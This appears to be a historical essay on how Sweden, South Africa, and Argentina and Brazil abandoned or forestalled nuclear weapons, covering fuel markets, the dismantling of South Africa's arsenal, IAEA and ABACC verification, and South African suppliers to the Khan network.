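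Erlander had begun to have doubts in 1957. A party committee that he chaired, with members from both sides, recommended waiting until at least the mid-1960s. In 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable, but he did not campaign against them in public.

### What "protection research" covered

Parliament had ruled out research aimed directly at designing a bomb. The government's instructions to FOA for 1960–61 also prohibited research meant to produce technical and economic information for making or testing one. Both rules were hard to apply because researchers who want to protect people from a nuclear weapon need to know what it does, and that depends partly on its design. American officials had the same difficulty with defensive research on germs.

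FOA continued to do a good deal of weapons work. In 1960 AE completed studies for FOA on making weapons-grade plutonium, with detailed costs and staffing. The head of the army asked how narrow a nuclear shell could be, and FOA replied that a 15-centimetre gun could fire one weighing 40 kilograms. FOA also gave the aircraft maker Saab the outer dimensions of a 50-kiloton warhead, which Saab used in a missile study. FOA scientists compressed small samples of plutonium with explosives and, according to Arms Control Wonk, developed a prototype of the neutron source that starts the chain reaction.

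Swedes later argued about whether this was legal. In the mid-1980s the journalist Christer Larsson alleged that a small group had misled parliament and secretly prepared a bomb. An official inquiry by Olof Forssberg concluded in 1987 that FOA had kept within its limits. Jonter disagrees with both. Parliament had never banned everything that might help a bomb designer, and its defence committee was entitled to see the secret papers, but he thinks that FOA overstepped its instructions a few times before 1962. The cost estimates are the best evidence for this, because building shelters does not require knowing the price of a plutonium factory. FOA could answer that it was supplying the commander-in-chief, whom the instructions did not bind, but Jonter remarks that the ban would then have had little point. The government left the ban out of its instructions to FOA from 1962–63 onwards.

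So knowledge kept growing while politicians kept the decision open. According to Jonter, Sweden had a latent capability from 1955, meaning it could have built a weapon fairly quickly with civilian skills, plants and materials. He believes that in 1965 it could probably have made a first bomb within two years. Two years may be too short, because the military itself estimated in 1965 that it would take five and a half years to get from decision to production.

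Sweden lacked several things in 1968:

- It had no reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, and no stock of weapons-grade plutonium.
- It did not have enough heavy water that was free of foreign inspection.
- It had no metallurgical laboratory able to shape the plutonium and assemble a bomb, and FOA had not quite finished the design.
- Saab's Lansen and Draken aircraft needed further work before they could carry one.

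Most of these were large plants or materials that other governments controlled. This is a problem for Joy's idea of limiting the pursuit of knowledge, because knowledge was the hardest part to hold back in Sweden. FOA had learned much of what it needed before parliament set any limit in 1958, and it kept learning under a programme that was supposed to exclude bomb design. It handled only about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in all its years of research.

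### How cheap American fuel removed the civilian case

Sweden might still have built the missing plants if its power industry had needed them. At the end of the 1950s the United States sharply lowered the price of enriched uranium, the fuel for light-water reactors. In 1959 a Swedish government advisory body calculated that domestic uranium would cost 70 percent more than American imports. Its members from private industry wanted to import, even if that meant foreign inspections. The majority still voted for a uranium plant at Ranstad for self-sufficiency, but the price of American fuel kept falling.

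In 1965 a private consortium ordered Sweden's first commercial light-water reactor, for Oskarshamn. The following year the United States guaranteed enough uranium for the first six Swedish power reactors until 1996, and Sweden promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. Weapons-grade plutonium is also harder to get from the spent fuel of a light-water reactor than from that of a heavy-water reactor.

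The rest of the plutonium route then lost its civilian purpose. AE's managing director had already said in 1960 that there was no civilian need for a Swedish heavy-water plant, because the United States sold heavy water far more cheaply on condition that it was not used for weapons. AE had bought land at Sannäs, on the west coast, for a reprocessing plant that would have cost about 116 million kronor, but Sweden was a partner in a European plant at Mol in Belgium that could do the same work for the power industry. Even Marviken was redesigned to use imported enriched uranium, which would have put it under foreign control. AE abandoned the reactor in 1970 without ever running it, after light-water reactors had become cheaper and engineers had found serious safety problems in its design.

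From 1965, therefore, a Swedish bomb would have needed its own military reactor, and the power programme could no longer cover part of the cost. The defence command wanted to prepare for such a reactor and to stockpile heavy water and uranium. FOA asked for 6 million kronor for research to support this. The government refused in the 1966 budget and gave FOA half that sum for other defence studies. Jonter regards this as the practical end of Sweden's bomb plans, two years before the treaty.

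It is not certain that the United States cut its prices to stop countries like Sweden. Jonter treats this as American policy in his 2019 article, though in 2001 he left the question open. In January 1963 the Swedish chemist Jan Rydberg raised this possibility with Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg denied any political motive, then asked whether Sweden was planning a bomb.

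A Swedish power company could buy cheaper fuel and still sell electricity, so it gave up the plutonium route without giving up its business. The market helped renunciation because the fuel that was less useful for weapons was also the better buy, and because a main supplier was a government that opposed a Swedish bomb and could attach conditions. Neither would be true in a field where the most dangerous technique is also the most profitable.

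### Why Sweden stopped

Public opinion cannot fully explain why Sweden gave up the bomb, because the government had already chosen to wait when supporters of the weapon still slightly outnumbered opponents. Opinion probably mattered more in 1966, when a minister who wanted to pay for a purely military reactor would have had to defend it to a public four to one against the bomb.

The armed forces had also lost enthusiasm for the bomb. The 1962 study group believed that Sweden could afford 100 bombs without serious cuts elsewhere, but the services were less sure. The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the money, and the air force feared that the bomb would threaten its new fighter. In 1965 the commander-in-chief called the bomb a political matter and asked only for research funds. The American services had been similarly unenthusiastic about germ weapons, which made it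 easier for Nixon to overrule the Joint Chiefs.

The United States worked against a Swedish bomb in ways besides selling fuel. By 1960 it firmly opposed one, and Sweden's reliance on American missile technology gave it some leverage. That year the US National Security Council declared that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or United Nations response. Jonter has found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government. Swedish commanders nevertheless seem to have concluded that American nuclear weapons now protected them, which made it easier to give up plans for their own. Arms Control Wonk cites hints of a secret understanding, such as Swedish runways lengthened for strategic bombers that Sweden did not own, but few documents confirm it.

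Jonter finds it hard to imagine the outcome without Erlander's skilful management. Erlander held his party together, but he had started out in favour of the bomb. Postponement led to renunciation because opinion, American policy and the price of fuel all shifted against a Swedish bomb while he waited. If enriched uranium had stayed scarce, the same delay might have left Sweden with a working reactor at Marviken, Swedish fuel and a much shorter path to a weapon. The change in the fuel market therefore looks at least as important as Erlander's patience. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, also lists stronger international norms against proliferation among the causes, although the treaty itself came too late to do more than make the decision binding.

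### What Sweden kept

The nuclear industry lost little. In 1968 AE's design and fuel departments joined ASEA's nuclear department in a new company, ASEA-ATOM, which took over the orders for light-water reactors and could use much of what AE had learned from heavy-water ones. In 2025 six power reactors were still running, and parliament approved state loans for new ones.

FOA moved people and equipment from weapons work into materials research, and by 1972 it had shut down and decontaminated its plutonium laboratories. Many of its weapons researchers turned to disarmament, where they could advise Swedish diplomats on nuclear weapons.

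Sweden kept some of the plutonium until 2012, when it sent 3.3 kilograms to the United States, a little over half of what FOA's 1955 design required for one bomb. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Sweden to export plutonium to the United States* (2012), most of it came from Ågesta fuel that the plant at Mol had reprocessed in 1969, and Sweden had stored it under safeguards since the 1970s. Smaller amounts had come from the United States and Britain for weapons research, as the foreign minister, Carl Bildt, acknowledged in The Local's *Sweden secretly shipped plutonium to US* (2012). Spent fuel from the power stations still contains plutonium, but Sweden has no plant to extract it.

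The weapons debate has since returned. Sweden joined NATO in 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The government announced that Swedish fighters would take part in Steadfast Noon, NATO's annual nuclear exercise, in October 2026 (Regeringskansliet, *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon*, 2026). The next month, Sweden and France held a joint nuclear-deterrence exercise without actual nuclear weapons (Ruitenberg, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*, 2026). Jimmie Åkesson, who leads the Sweden Democrats, has urged the country to revive its old programme and consider nuclear weapons of its own. But in a poll from early 2026, about 17 percent of Swedes supported developing such weapons and 68 percent opposed it, almost exactly the same as in 1965 (Zhuravlov, 2026, summarising a Bloomberg report for the Ukrainian outlet DSnews).

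## South Africa dismantles six nuclear weapons

Sweden stopped well short of a bomb, but South Africa built six, kept them secret and took them apart in 1990 and 1991. It is the only country to have destroyed an entire nuclear arsenal that it made itself. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan later returned the Soviet weapons they had inherited.

### From mining to a deterrent

South Africa was a large producer of uranium when its scientists began working on enrichment in the 1960s. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) and oversaw the dismantling, described the original aim as "mineral beneficiation", or processing a mineral at home so that it sells for more. By 1969 the scientists had a promising process of their own. The prime minister, John Vorster, announced it to parliament in July 1970 as a peaceful project, and in 1971 work began on the Y Plant, a pilot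 factory near Pretoria.

The weapons program also began as civilian research. In the 1960s the United States was developing nuclear explosives for construction work, and in 1969 a South African committee began to study their use in mining. The minister of mines approved secret research in 1971. The engineers chose a gun-type device, in which a propellant fires one piece of highly enriched uranium (HEU) into another so that the combined mass is large enough to sustain a chain reaction. It is the simplest kind of nuclear bomb, and the United States used one on Hiroshima. In May 1974 a small team tested a scale model with a non-nuclear projectile.

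Officials disagree about when the project became military. Stumpf puts the change in about 1977. The International Atomic Energy Agency's report *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) puts it in 1974, when Vorster redirected the work toward a limited deterrent. If the earlier date is right, the peaceful phase lasted only three years. In either case, the engineers did not have to start again, because a nuclear device built to break rock can also be used as a bomb.

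The government had come to feel surrounded. A coup in Portugal in 1974 led to the independence of Angola and Mozambique, and from 1975 Soviet-backed Cuban troops built up in Angola, eventually reaching 50,000. Apartheid had left South Africa with few allies and a shrinking number of arms suppliers. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite detected two shafts in the Kalahari desert that engineers had prepared for an underground test. The superpowers protested, and Vorster had the site abandoned.

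In April 1978 he approved a three-phase strategy. At first, South Africa would neither confirm nor deny having the bomb. If an enemy threatened its territory, it would consider telling the United States and perhaps other powers in confidence, hoping they would step in. If they did not, it would consider announcing the weapons or testing one underground. Stumpf writes that nobody ever intended to use the weapons offensively and that the strategy never went beyond the first phase.

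Stumpf also blames the United States for pushing his country further. In 1976 it stopped supplying fuel for SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor, and a 1978 law blocked fuel for the Koeberg power station, although both came under IAEA safeguards. Stumpf thinks Washington lost what little influence it had as a result. The embargo cannot have started the programme, since Vorster had approved a test site two years before it began. But it gave the Y Plant a second purpose, because SAFARI-1 now needed South African fuel. By contrast, the United States sold Sweden cheap fuel with conditions attached.

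### Six bombs for R680 million

The Y Plant produced its first HEU in January 1978. In August 1979 a chemical reaction in the process gas shut it down, and it made no more HEU for almost two years. Before the shutdown it had supplied enough for one device, which the AEC completed in November 1979 with 55 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 80 percent. The device could have been used only for a demonstration in a test shaft.

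Armscor, the state arms company, took over designing and building the later weapons. It finished a prototype that an aircraft could carry in December 1982, but engineers spent years on safety and security, and the first fully approved model was not ready until August 1987. Four more followed by late 1989. NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, estimates the yield of each at 10 to 18 kilotons. President P. W. Botha had decided in 1985 to stop at seven bombs and to end work on plutonium weapons.

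*South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) reports that about 1,000 people worked on the programme over its life, and about 400 at its height. Stumpf puts the total cost at less than R680 million over ten years, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. The rand was worth far more in the early 1980s, so the dollar figure understates what the government spent at the time. *White Elephants* (Babbage, 2004) gives another official estimate of R750 million, and the African National Congress (ANC), the main black liberation movement, suspected that secret budgets hid millions more.

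Even the higher figure is small for a nuclear arsenal. Stumpf concluded that neither cost nor technology need stop a reasonably advanced industrial country with modest aims from building nuclear weapons. This only slightly weakens Joy's description of nuclear weapons as the product of huge efforts, because South Africa had its own uranium mines and still took about seven years from the start of construction at the Y Plant to produce its first HEU.

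### From the order to the announcement

F. W. de Klerk, who had known about the bombs since he was minister responsible for mines and energy, became president in September 1989. Within two weeks he appointed a committee of experts to review the bombs. Stumpf later recalled that the committee never discussed whether to get rid of the weapons, only how to do it. De Klerk approved its plan in principle in November. The Y Plant closed on 1 February 1990, and on 26 February he gave a written order to dismantle the six bombs and the unfinished seventh, melt down the HEU and return it to the AEC.

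Stumpf chaired the committee that supervised the work, and de Klerk appointed a retired professor, Wynand Mouton, to audit it. Destroying one half of every device first would have disabled the whole arsenal quickly, but de Klerk chose to dismantle the bombs one at a time so that South Africa kept a deterrent until the last was gone. Mouton thought the slower method would also help the staff get used to the decision.

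The team began dismantling the first bomb in July 1990 and had essentially finished by the end of June 1991. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July as a state without nuclear weapons. The last of the HEU reached the AEC on the night of 5 September, eight weeks after accession but before the safeguards agreement of 16 September. De Klerk gave the order to dismantle in early 1990, and the FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023) dates the dismantling itself to then. Stumpf and the IAEA, which audited the HEU transfers, agree on the later dates.

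De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until 24 March 1993. The NPT had not obliged him to reveal a programme that had already ended. By the time he spoke, the press was alleging that South Africa had hidden part of its stock of enriched uranium. A week earlier he had ordered officials to destroy the programme's remaining documents, and they finished the day before the speech.

### Why de Klerk gave up the bombs

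The first reason De Klerk gave was that the threat had ended. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba had agreed on the withdrawal of Cuban troops and the independence of Namibia, which South Africa had ruled. De Klerk also cited the fall of the Berlin Wall and the collapse of Soviet communism. But the Wall fell in November 1989, two months after he had set up his committee, so it can only have confirmed a choice he had largely made. He told Robin Möser much the same in 2017, recalling that the changed situation had left possible opponents without arguments.

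Babbage doubts that a smaller threat alone explains the decision. A few secret bombs cost little to keep and did not endanger South Africa, so the government could have left them in the vault even if it no longer needed them. Something else must explain why it hurried to dismantle them.

South Africa may have dismantled its weapons to gain international acceptance. *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (van Wyk and Möser, 2019) cites a foreign ministry memorandum from September 1988, a year before de Klerk took office. Its author argued that the supposed deterrent had not stopped ANC attacks, boycotts or sanctions, that confirming its existence might provoke the great powers into attacking first, and that using a bomb would ruin the government that used it. The foreign minister, Pik Botha, urged de Klerk to improve South Africa's standing by releasing Nelson Mandela, dismantling the bombs and joining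 the NPT.

Babbage objects that the world had isolated South Africa because of apartheid, so ending apartheid would have been enough to end the isolation. She may be right about trade in general, but nuclear trade had a separate obstacle. The 1978 American law barred transfers of nuclear technology to countries outside the NPT, whatever their domestic politics, and South Africa could join the treaty only as a state without nuclear weapons. The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions after South Africa joined.

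Babbage favours a third explanation, that de Klerk wanted to keep the bomb from a future ANC government. The treaty would bind his successors, and he acted long before they could learn what they would inherit. Niel Barnard, who headed the National Intelligence Service, later called this an important reason and said he had worried about Mandela's closeness to the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi. There is also some support in a foreign ministry note of November 1989, which records that the AEC wanted to join the treaty as soon as possible in view of a possible ANC takeover.

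Stumpf denied that de Klerk gave up the weapons because he feared the ANC would inherit them. He said that handing power from a white minority to a black majority was complicated enough without nuclear weapons. De Klerk never gave fear of the ANC as a reason either, although both men would have found it hard to admit after 1994. The handling of the highly enriched uranium counts somewhat against Babbage's argument. The government melted it down but kept it in the country, and an ANC-led government took charge of it in 1994. Anyone who feared an ANC bomb was therefore relying on foreign inspectors to prevent one.

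The wish for international acceptance explains the most about South Africa's decision, because the foreign ministry had argued for disarmament on those grounds before de Klerk came to power and because joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty required it. Fear of the ANC clearly influenced some officials and may have hastened the dismantling. The end of the war in Angola made it easy to win support for the decision.

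It also helped that few people were in a position to object. In 1988 Armscor still wanted to develop the weapons further, and a new $10 million laboratory for more advanced designs was nearly ready when de Klerk took office. But van Wyk and Möser find that by 1989 the company saw a better future in satellites and conventional weapons. De Klerk remembered no forceful opposition. The public did not know about the bombs, so it could not campaign for or against them, and the state owned every factory involved. Like Nixon, de Klerk was ordering his own departments to give up weapons that their owners did not expect to use.

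### How the IAEA checked

In September 1991 the IAEA's member states asked its director general to verify that South Africa had declared all its nuclear material and installations. The investigation began in November and took 21 months. For most of that time South Africa had not told the inspectors about the bombs.

The inspectors' main method was a balance of uranium-235. Enrichment moves this isotope from one batch of uranium to another but does not create or destroy it. The amount entering a plant in natural uranium must therefore equal the total in the enriched product, the depleted leftovers, or "tails", and any losses. If the government had hidden some highly enriched uranium, the recorded output of uranium-235 would be less than the input.

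The tails made this hard. The Y Plant had left more than 270 cylinders of them, which held far more uranium-235 than the HEU did. One inspector recalled in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the American national laboratory PNNL, that the South Africans had attached no value to the tails and so had not measured them carefully. If the tails from such a plant held 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235, a 10 percent measurement error would amount to 100 kilograms, more than twice what the first South African device contained.

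The team found a discrepancy, which it disclosed in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). It then worked out how much HEU the Y Plant could have made, using thousands of operating records that included figures for electricity use, shutdowns and chemical losses. Many of these records went back to the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require a country to keep records for only five years.

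By September 1993 the IAEA had reduced the discrepancy enough to say it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared HEU matched both the uranium fed into the plant and the plant's capacity, though this did not prove that nothing was missing. A similar discrepancy at a larger plant, which made fuel for Koeberg, remained unresolved, but the IAEA gave it lower priority because the plant was designed to produce only low-enriched uranium. The AEC also refused to name the foreign suppliers of some of its imported uranium, so it withheld the shipping papers.

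Material accounting was much less useful for discovering what the uranium had been for. In 1992 the inspectors visited the Kalahari site and saw a corrugated metal building that their hosts described as an air force store and workshop. It was almost certainly the shed that South Africa had built over a test shaft in the late 1980s. The inspectors reported no evidence of nuclear testing, which was correct but incomplete. One of them, Demetrius Perricos, later told PNNL that the stock of HEU was too large for the SAFARI reactor alone, and that the agency would have had to raise the matter if de Klerk had not.

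After the announcement, weapons experts joined the team. They compared the serial numbers on surviving bomb parts with the logbooks, and confirmed from the transfer records that all the HEU supplied for the weapons had gone back to the AEC. They also advised the South Africans to destroy any part or drawing that could reveal the dimensions of the core. In July 1993 workers filled the test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete while inspectors watched. Reopening the shafts had to be harder or more expensive than digging new ones.

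Inspectors could verify the dismantlement because a bomb of this type needs some 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which is very hard to make and can be weighed. They had no comparable way to account for what a thousand people had learned while working on the program.

### What South Africa kept

South Africa kept its HEU and used some of it to produce medical isotopes. According to Babbage, it became the world's fourth-largest producer of these isotopes and earned millions of dollars a year from them. It still holds civilian HEU under safeguards. Koeberg kept generating electricity, and Armscor's machine tools were available for commercial work once they had been decontaminated.

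South Africa also continued its enrichment work after giving up the bomb, though not for long. In 1991 the AEC dropped its research on gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes, to concentrate on laser enrichment. It put the laser equipment in the building that had housed the high-enrichment end of the Y Plant. The plant that served Koeberg closed in March 1995 because it could not compete in a glutted world market, and in December 1997 the trade press reported that the laser project had ended. South African enrichment ended for economic reasons, since the treaty allowed both the plant and the laser project under inspection.

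The specialists also remained. In 1993 parliament made it a crime for South Africans to help anyone develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles to carry them. The act came into force that August, and within two years a Johannesburg engineering firm was violating it.

### South African suppliers to the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist, built a smuggling network that sold enrichment technology and operated in more than 30 countries. Gerhard Wisser, a German who lived in South Africa and ran Krisch Engineering, worked for the network for about a decade. He pleaded guilty in the Pretoria High Court in September 2007. According to the National Prosecuting Authority (2007), he admitted that in 1994 and 1995 he made three autoclaves for Pakistan's weapons programme and exported them. Enrichment plants use these vessels to heat solid uranium hexafluoride into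 a gas. He also admitted that he had systems made for a Libyan centrifuge plant between 1999 and 2003 and then tried to export them.

Wisser gave the Libyan work to another firm, Tradefin, near Johannesburg. Tradefin's equipment would have fed uranium gas into 1,000 centrifuges, connected them and drawn off the product. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, Tradefin's owner, Johan Meyer, had worked in South Africa's enrichment programme in the 1980s. Wisser had been involved in government contracts in the same period. Tradefin was also meant to make the centrifuge cylinders, and Wisser imported a special machine to make them. The partners dropped that part of the plan and sent the machine back to Dubai, and American investigators later found it in Libya.

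The Mail & Guardian (2006) reported that the partners drew up a false contract for water-treatment plants in Jordan and planned to ship the equipment through Mozambique. The shipment never left. In late 2003 Western governments intercepted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and the network began to collapse. When South African police raided Tradefin in September 2004, they found a two-storey enrichment plant packed for transport. Experts told DW that the plant could have produced enough uranium for several bombs a year.

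Meyer testified in exchange for his freedom. He admitted knowing that the system was for a nuclear plant, though his lawyer said Meyer had not known it was for Libya. Wisser received three years of correctional supervision and suspended prison terms, and forfeited €2.8 million and R6 million. His colleague Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer who was gravely ill, received a suspended sentence of 13 years.

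The disarmament did not cause this leak. The charges against Wisser concerned enrichment equipment, not bomb design, and South Africa would have had people who could handle uranium gas even if it had never built a weapon. The network also found suppliers in countries that had never had a bomb programme. The closure of the enrichment plants may have left some specialists looking for customers, but Meyer's payment, R38 million by Wisser's account, was reason enough to take the job. South Africa's new law let prosecutors punish the trade, and the IAEA's experts helped them show that the "water-treatment" equipment was for uranium enrichment. IAEA inspectors had spent 21 months accounting for uranium, finishing in September 1993, about a year before Wisser's first order for Pakistan.

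## Argentina and Brazil open their nuclear programmes to each other

Unlike South Africa, which had six bombs to take apart, Argentina and Brazil never built any, and historians still disagree about whether either country had a weapons programme to give up. But in a 1991 treaty, both renounced nuclear explosions of every kind and gave up much of their secrecy. Under the treaty, each country's engineers inspect the other's plants.

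### Was there a weapons programme?

Some scholars think Argentina and Brazil came close to an arms race. The two had long competed for first place in South America, and on this view each developed nuclear technology in case the other built a bomb. Other scholars think the generals suspected each other, and even made contingency plans for war, but never felt threatened enough to need nuclear weapons. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) draws on newly declassified papers and interviews with officials, and mostly supports the second view. Some Brazilian officers hoped for a weapons programme one day, but they never dominated. Brazil's navy, which won the struggle for money and control, argued against a bomb and wanted reactors for submarines.

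In *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018), Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra also found no evidence that either country had run a programme to produce weapons. José Goldemberg is not neutral, since he had argued in 1991 that Brazil should solve its economic problems and do without nuclear weapons. But he and his coauthors report the evidence that fits their conclusion worst. According to one history they cite, President Ernesto Geisel told his National Security Council in the 1970s that Brazil did not intend to build nuclear weapons but should keep the option open. In November 1984 the council's secretary, General Venturini, signed a secret paper that listed nuclear explosives for "peaceful purposes" among the programme's aims.

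The Brazilian air force had a shaft at Serra do Cachimbo, its site in the Amazon. In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the site might be for nuclear tests, which the government denied until 1990. A submarine reactor does not need a test shaft, so somebody in the armed forces wanted to be ready for a nuclear explosion, though nobody has shown that they had a device to test.

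Both countries had enrichment plants outside safeguards. In 1975 Brazil had agreed to buy eight power reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, all under inspection. The United States kept the Germans from supplying centrifuges, and the untried process the Germans offered instead failed. The Brazilian armed forces then began three secret programmes. The air force tried to enrich uranium with lasers, and the army planned a graphite reactor that could have made plutonium. The navy developed centrifuges, later at Aramar, about 100 kilometres from São Paulo, and only the navy succeeded. Spektor attributes the duplication to rivalry over tight budgets.

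Argentina meanwhile built a plant at Pilcaniyeu, near Bariloche, and announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter uranium-235 crosses slightly more easily. Argentina had also produced plutonium on a laboratory scale and was building a reprocessing plant.

By the end of the 1980s the Brazilian navy had enriched uranium to 20 percent, a level that already requires most of the separation work needed to reach weapons grade. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and at 20 percent only four of the 140 remain. But the navy was working on a small scale, and Spektor found that any talk of highly enriched uranium referred to a distant future.

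Both countries also claimed a right to peaceful nuclear explosions, the same idea that had started South Africa's bomb. Their diplomats insisted on this right when negotiating the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America. Neither country brought the treaty into force at home for decades. Venturini said in 1995 that his paper had meant engineering work, such as opening a channel.

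"Latent capability" is a more accurate term than "weapons programme" for what Argentina and Brazil had. Both had enrichment plants, but no one has found a finished bomb design from either country. Sweden, by contrast, had most of a design but lacked the plants to make fissile material.

### From a quarrel over dams to open plants

In the 1970s the two governments quarrelled mainly about water. Brazil and Paraguay wanted to build the Itaipu dam on the Paraná River, and Argentina feared that it would spoil the Corpus dam, which Argentina and Paraguay planned to build downstream. The two countries' nuclear engineers got on better, and Jorge Cosentino, who ran Argentina's Atucha power station, received a Brazilian engineer there in 1973. In 1974, a few weeks after India tested a nuclear device, he received a delegation from Brazil's War College. His case for cooperation survives in Brazilian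 archives, according to *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025). He argued that the two countries could learn from each other because Argentina had chosen natural uranium and Brazil enriched uranium, and that working together would answer foreign accusations that they wanted a bomb. Brazil's foreign minister passed the idea on to President Geisel, who wrote on the memorandum that cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had settled the Itaipu dispute.

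Outsiders were already proposing inspections in the 1970s. In 1974 West German diplomats suggested a South American inspectorate modelled on Euratom, the European nuclear agency, which would have made it easier to sell Brazil sensitive technology. In 1977 the American congressman Paul Findley proposed that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other's plants. The Argentine foreign ministry liked the idea, but Brazil and the Carter administration dismissed it.

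Argentina and Brazil settled the dam dispute in October 1979. The following May, João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina in more than four decades, and the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Both countries were still under military rule, so the opening began before their return to democracy. Neither side promised to forgo nuclear weapons. They mainly shared a grievance over foreign restrictions on nuclear supplies. After the Indian test, the main exporters had formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales, and the United States had withdrawn its guarantee of fuel for Brazil's first power reactor. Spektor writes that both militaries saw cooperation as a way to protect their programmes from outside pressure.

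The Falklands War of 1982 also helped. Brazil stayed officially neutral but took over Argentina's consular work in Britain and made it harder for British warships to refuel on its coast. Afterwards both armed forces worried more about distant powers and less about each other. Argentina told Brazil about Pilcaniyeu before telling the public in 1983, and in 1987 President José Sarney wrote to his Argentine counterpart, Raúl Alfonsín, about Brazil's centrifuges.

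Military rule ended in Argentina in 1983, when Alfonsín became president, and in Brazil in 1985. In May 1985 Alfonsín's government proposed a system of mutual control, and in November he and Sarney signed a declaration at Iguaçu that committed both countries to peaceful uses and created a joint commission. Alfonsín showed Sarney the Pilcaniyeu plant in July 1987, and Sarney showed him Aramar in April 1988. The visits verified very little, because a president on a tour cannot tell how much uranium has passed through a plant. But they ended the secrecy around both plants and asserted the presidents' authority over officers who had objected. Sarney could not agree to regular inspections because of trouble with his military, and his government was still denying the Cachimbo site. Argentine officials knew about the site and decided not to let it end the talks.

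Fernando Collor, who took office in Brazil in 1990, stopped the secret military programme but kept the submarine project, under civilian oversight. In September he went to Cachimbo and threw a spadeful of lime onto the test site. Investigators found no significant weapons work at the military laboratories. In November he and Carlos Menem, Alfonsín's successor, approved a common system of nuclear accounting. On 18 July 1991 their governments signed a treaty in Guadalajara, Mexico, that created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system.

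The treaty also ended the claim to peaceful nuclear explosions. Brazil's 1988 constitution allowed nuclear activities only for peaceful purposes, which could still permit a "peaceful" bomb. The negotiators closed this gap by banning every nuclear explosive, because "at present no technical distinction can be made" between peaceful and military devices. Nixon had widened his ban to toxins for much the same reason. Argentina and Brazil gave up almost nothing by accepting the wider ban, because no construction company wanted to dig canals with nuclear explosives.

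### How ABACC works

Under the common system, plants keep records of the nuclear material they receive, send out and hold. Each government sends ABACC a report of every change in stocks, a balance for each period and a list of the material physically present. Inspectors then compare the records with the material. According to NTI, they audit documents, count items, measure material without damaging it, take samples, and check cameras and seals. If the records and the material do not match, ABACC can order a special inspection with wider access.

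The inspectors have ordinary jobs in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions across the border. Dunlap (2022), in *ABACC to the future*, interviewed two of the agency's directors, who saw this as a strength because ABACC can send people who know a type of plant in detail, which an IAEA inspector may not. The agency is also cheap to run, with a budget of about $5 million a year split between the two countries. It has no laboratories of its own, so Argentine chemists may analyse Brazilian samples.

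The scientists who drafted the accounting system had expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other country directly. Collor and Menem surprised them by announcing a separate agency, ABACC, instead. If Brazil's commission found uranium missing in Argentina, Brazil would in effect be accusing Argentina, whereas an agency that belonged to both countries could investigate first. A Brazilian safeguards expert compared ABACC to cotton between two crystals. Brazil wanted the same kind of buffer between itself and the IAEA, partly because it feared industrial espionage, a worry that chemical companies would also have about weapons inspectors.

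In the 1980s some American and European observers feared that Argentina and Brazil would build a joint bomb. Mutual inspection alone could not have reassured them, since the two countries could have cheated together. Argentina and Brazil therefore also signed the Quadripartite Agreement with ABACC and the IAEA in December 1991, and it took effect in March 1994. Under the agreement, the IAEA makes its own measurements and draws its own conclusions, although it coordinates inspections and shares some equipment with ABACC. IAEA inspectors at first doubted that ABACC could do technical work of this kind, and they took about three years to change their minds.

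In 2025 ABACC had 75 facilities under safeguards, 98 available inspectors and 45 surveillance cameras in place, and it carried out 119 inspections. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records 112 inspections in 2024, 17 of them unannounced, and another 61 visits to check plant designs. Inspectors spent 387 working days in Brazil and 156 in Argentina, although Argentina had twice as many facilities. Part of the difference came from one Brazilian power station, where inspectors watched the transfer of spent fuel into dry storage almost continuously from April to September. ABACC found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments.

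Accounting works best on material that a country has declared, and it can miss sites like the empty shaft at Cachimbo, which contained no uranium. To help inspectors look for undeclared work, the IAEA offers an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives them more information and access to more places. Brazil regards it as voluntary, and in 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group recognised the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative to the Protocol.

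Joy's inspectors would have needed access to companies' secrets, and ABACC is fairly good evidence that engineers from a rival country can work inside sensitive plants. But its inspectors monitor 75 known facilities and a material they can weigh. The directors also doubted that others could easily copy the arrangement. One of them, Sonia Fernández Moreno, told Dunlap that engineers in the two countries had come to trust each other before politicians did.

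### Why so few people objected

Presidents made the main decisions, but they needed the cooperation of people who could have obstructed them. The scientists had little to lose, since they kept their plants under the treaty and some of them became inspectors. Many had trained together in Europe and the United States, and Spektor found no sign that they ever seriously suspected each other of wanting weapons. They were more afraid that Western governments would keep refusing them technology.

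The Brazilian navy kept the project it cared about most, while the army and air force lost projects of little value. Goldemberg and colleagues describe the army's reactor as economically unfeasible, and the air force's lasers never got beyond the laboratory.

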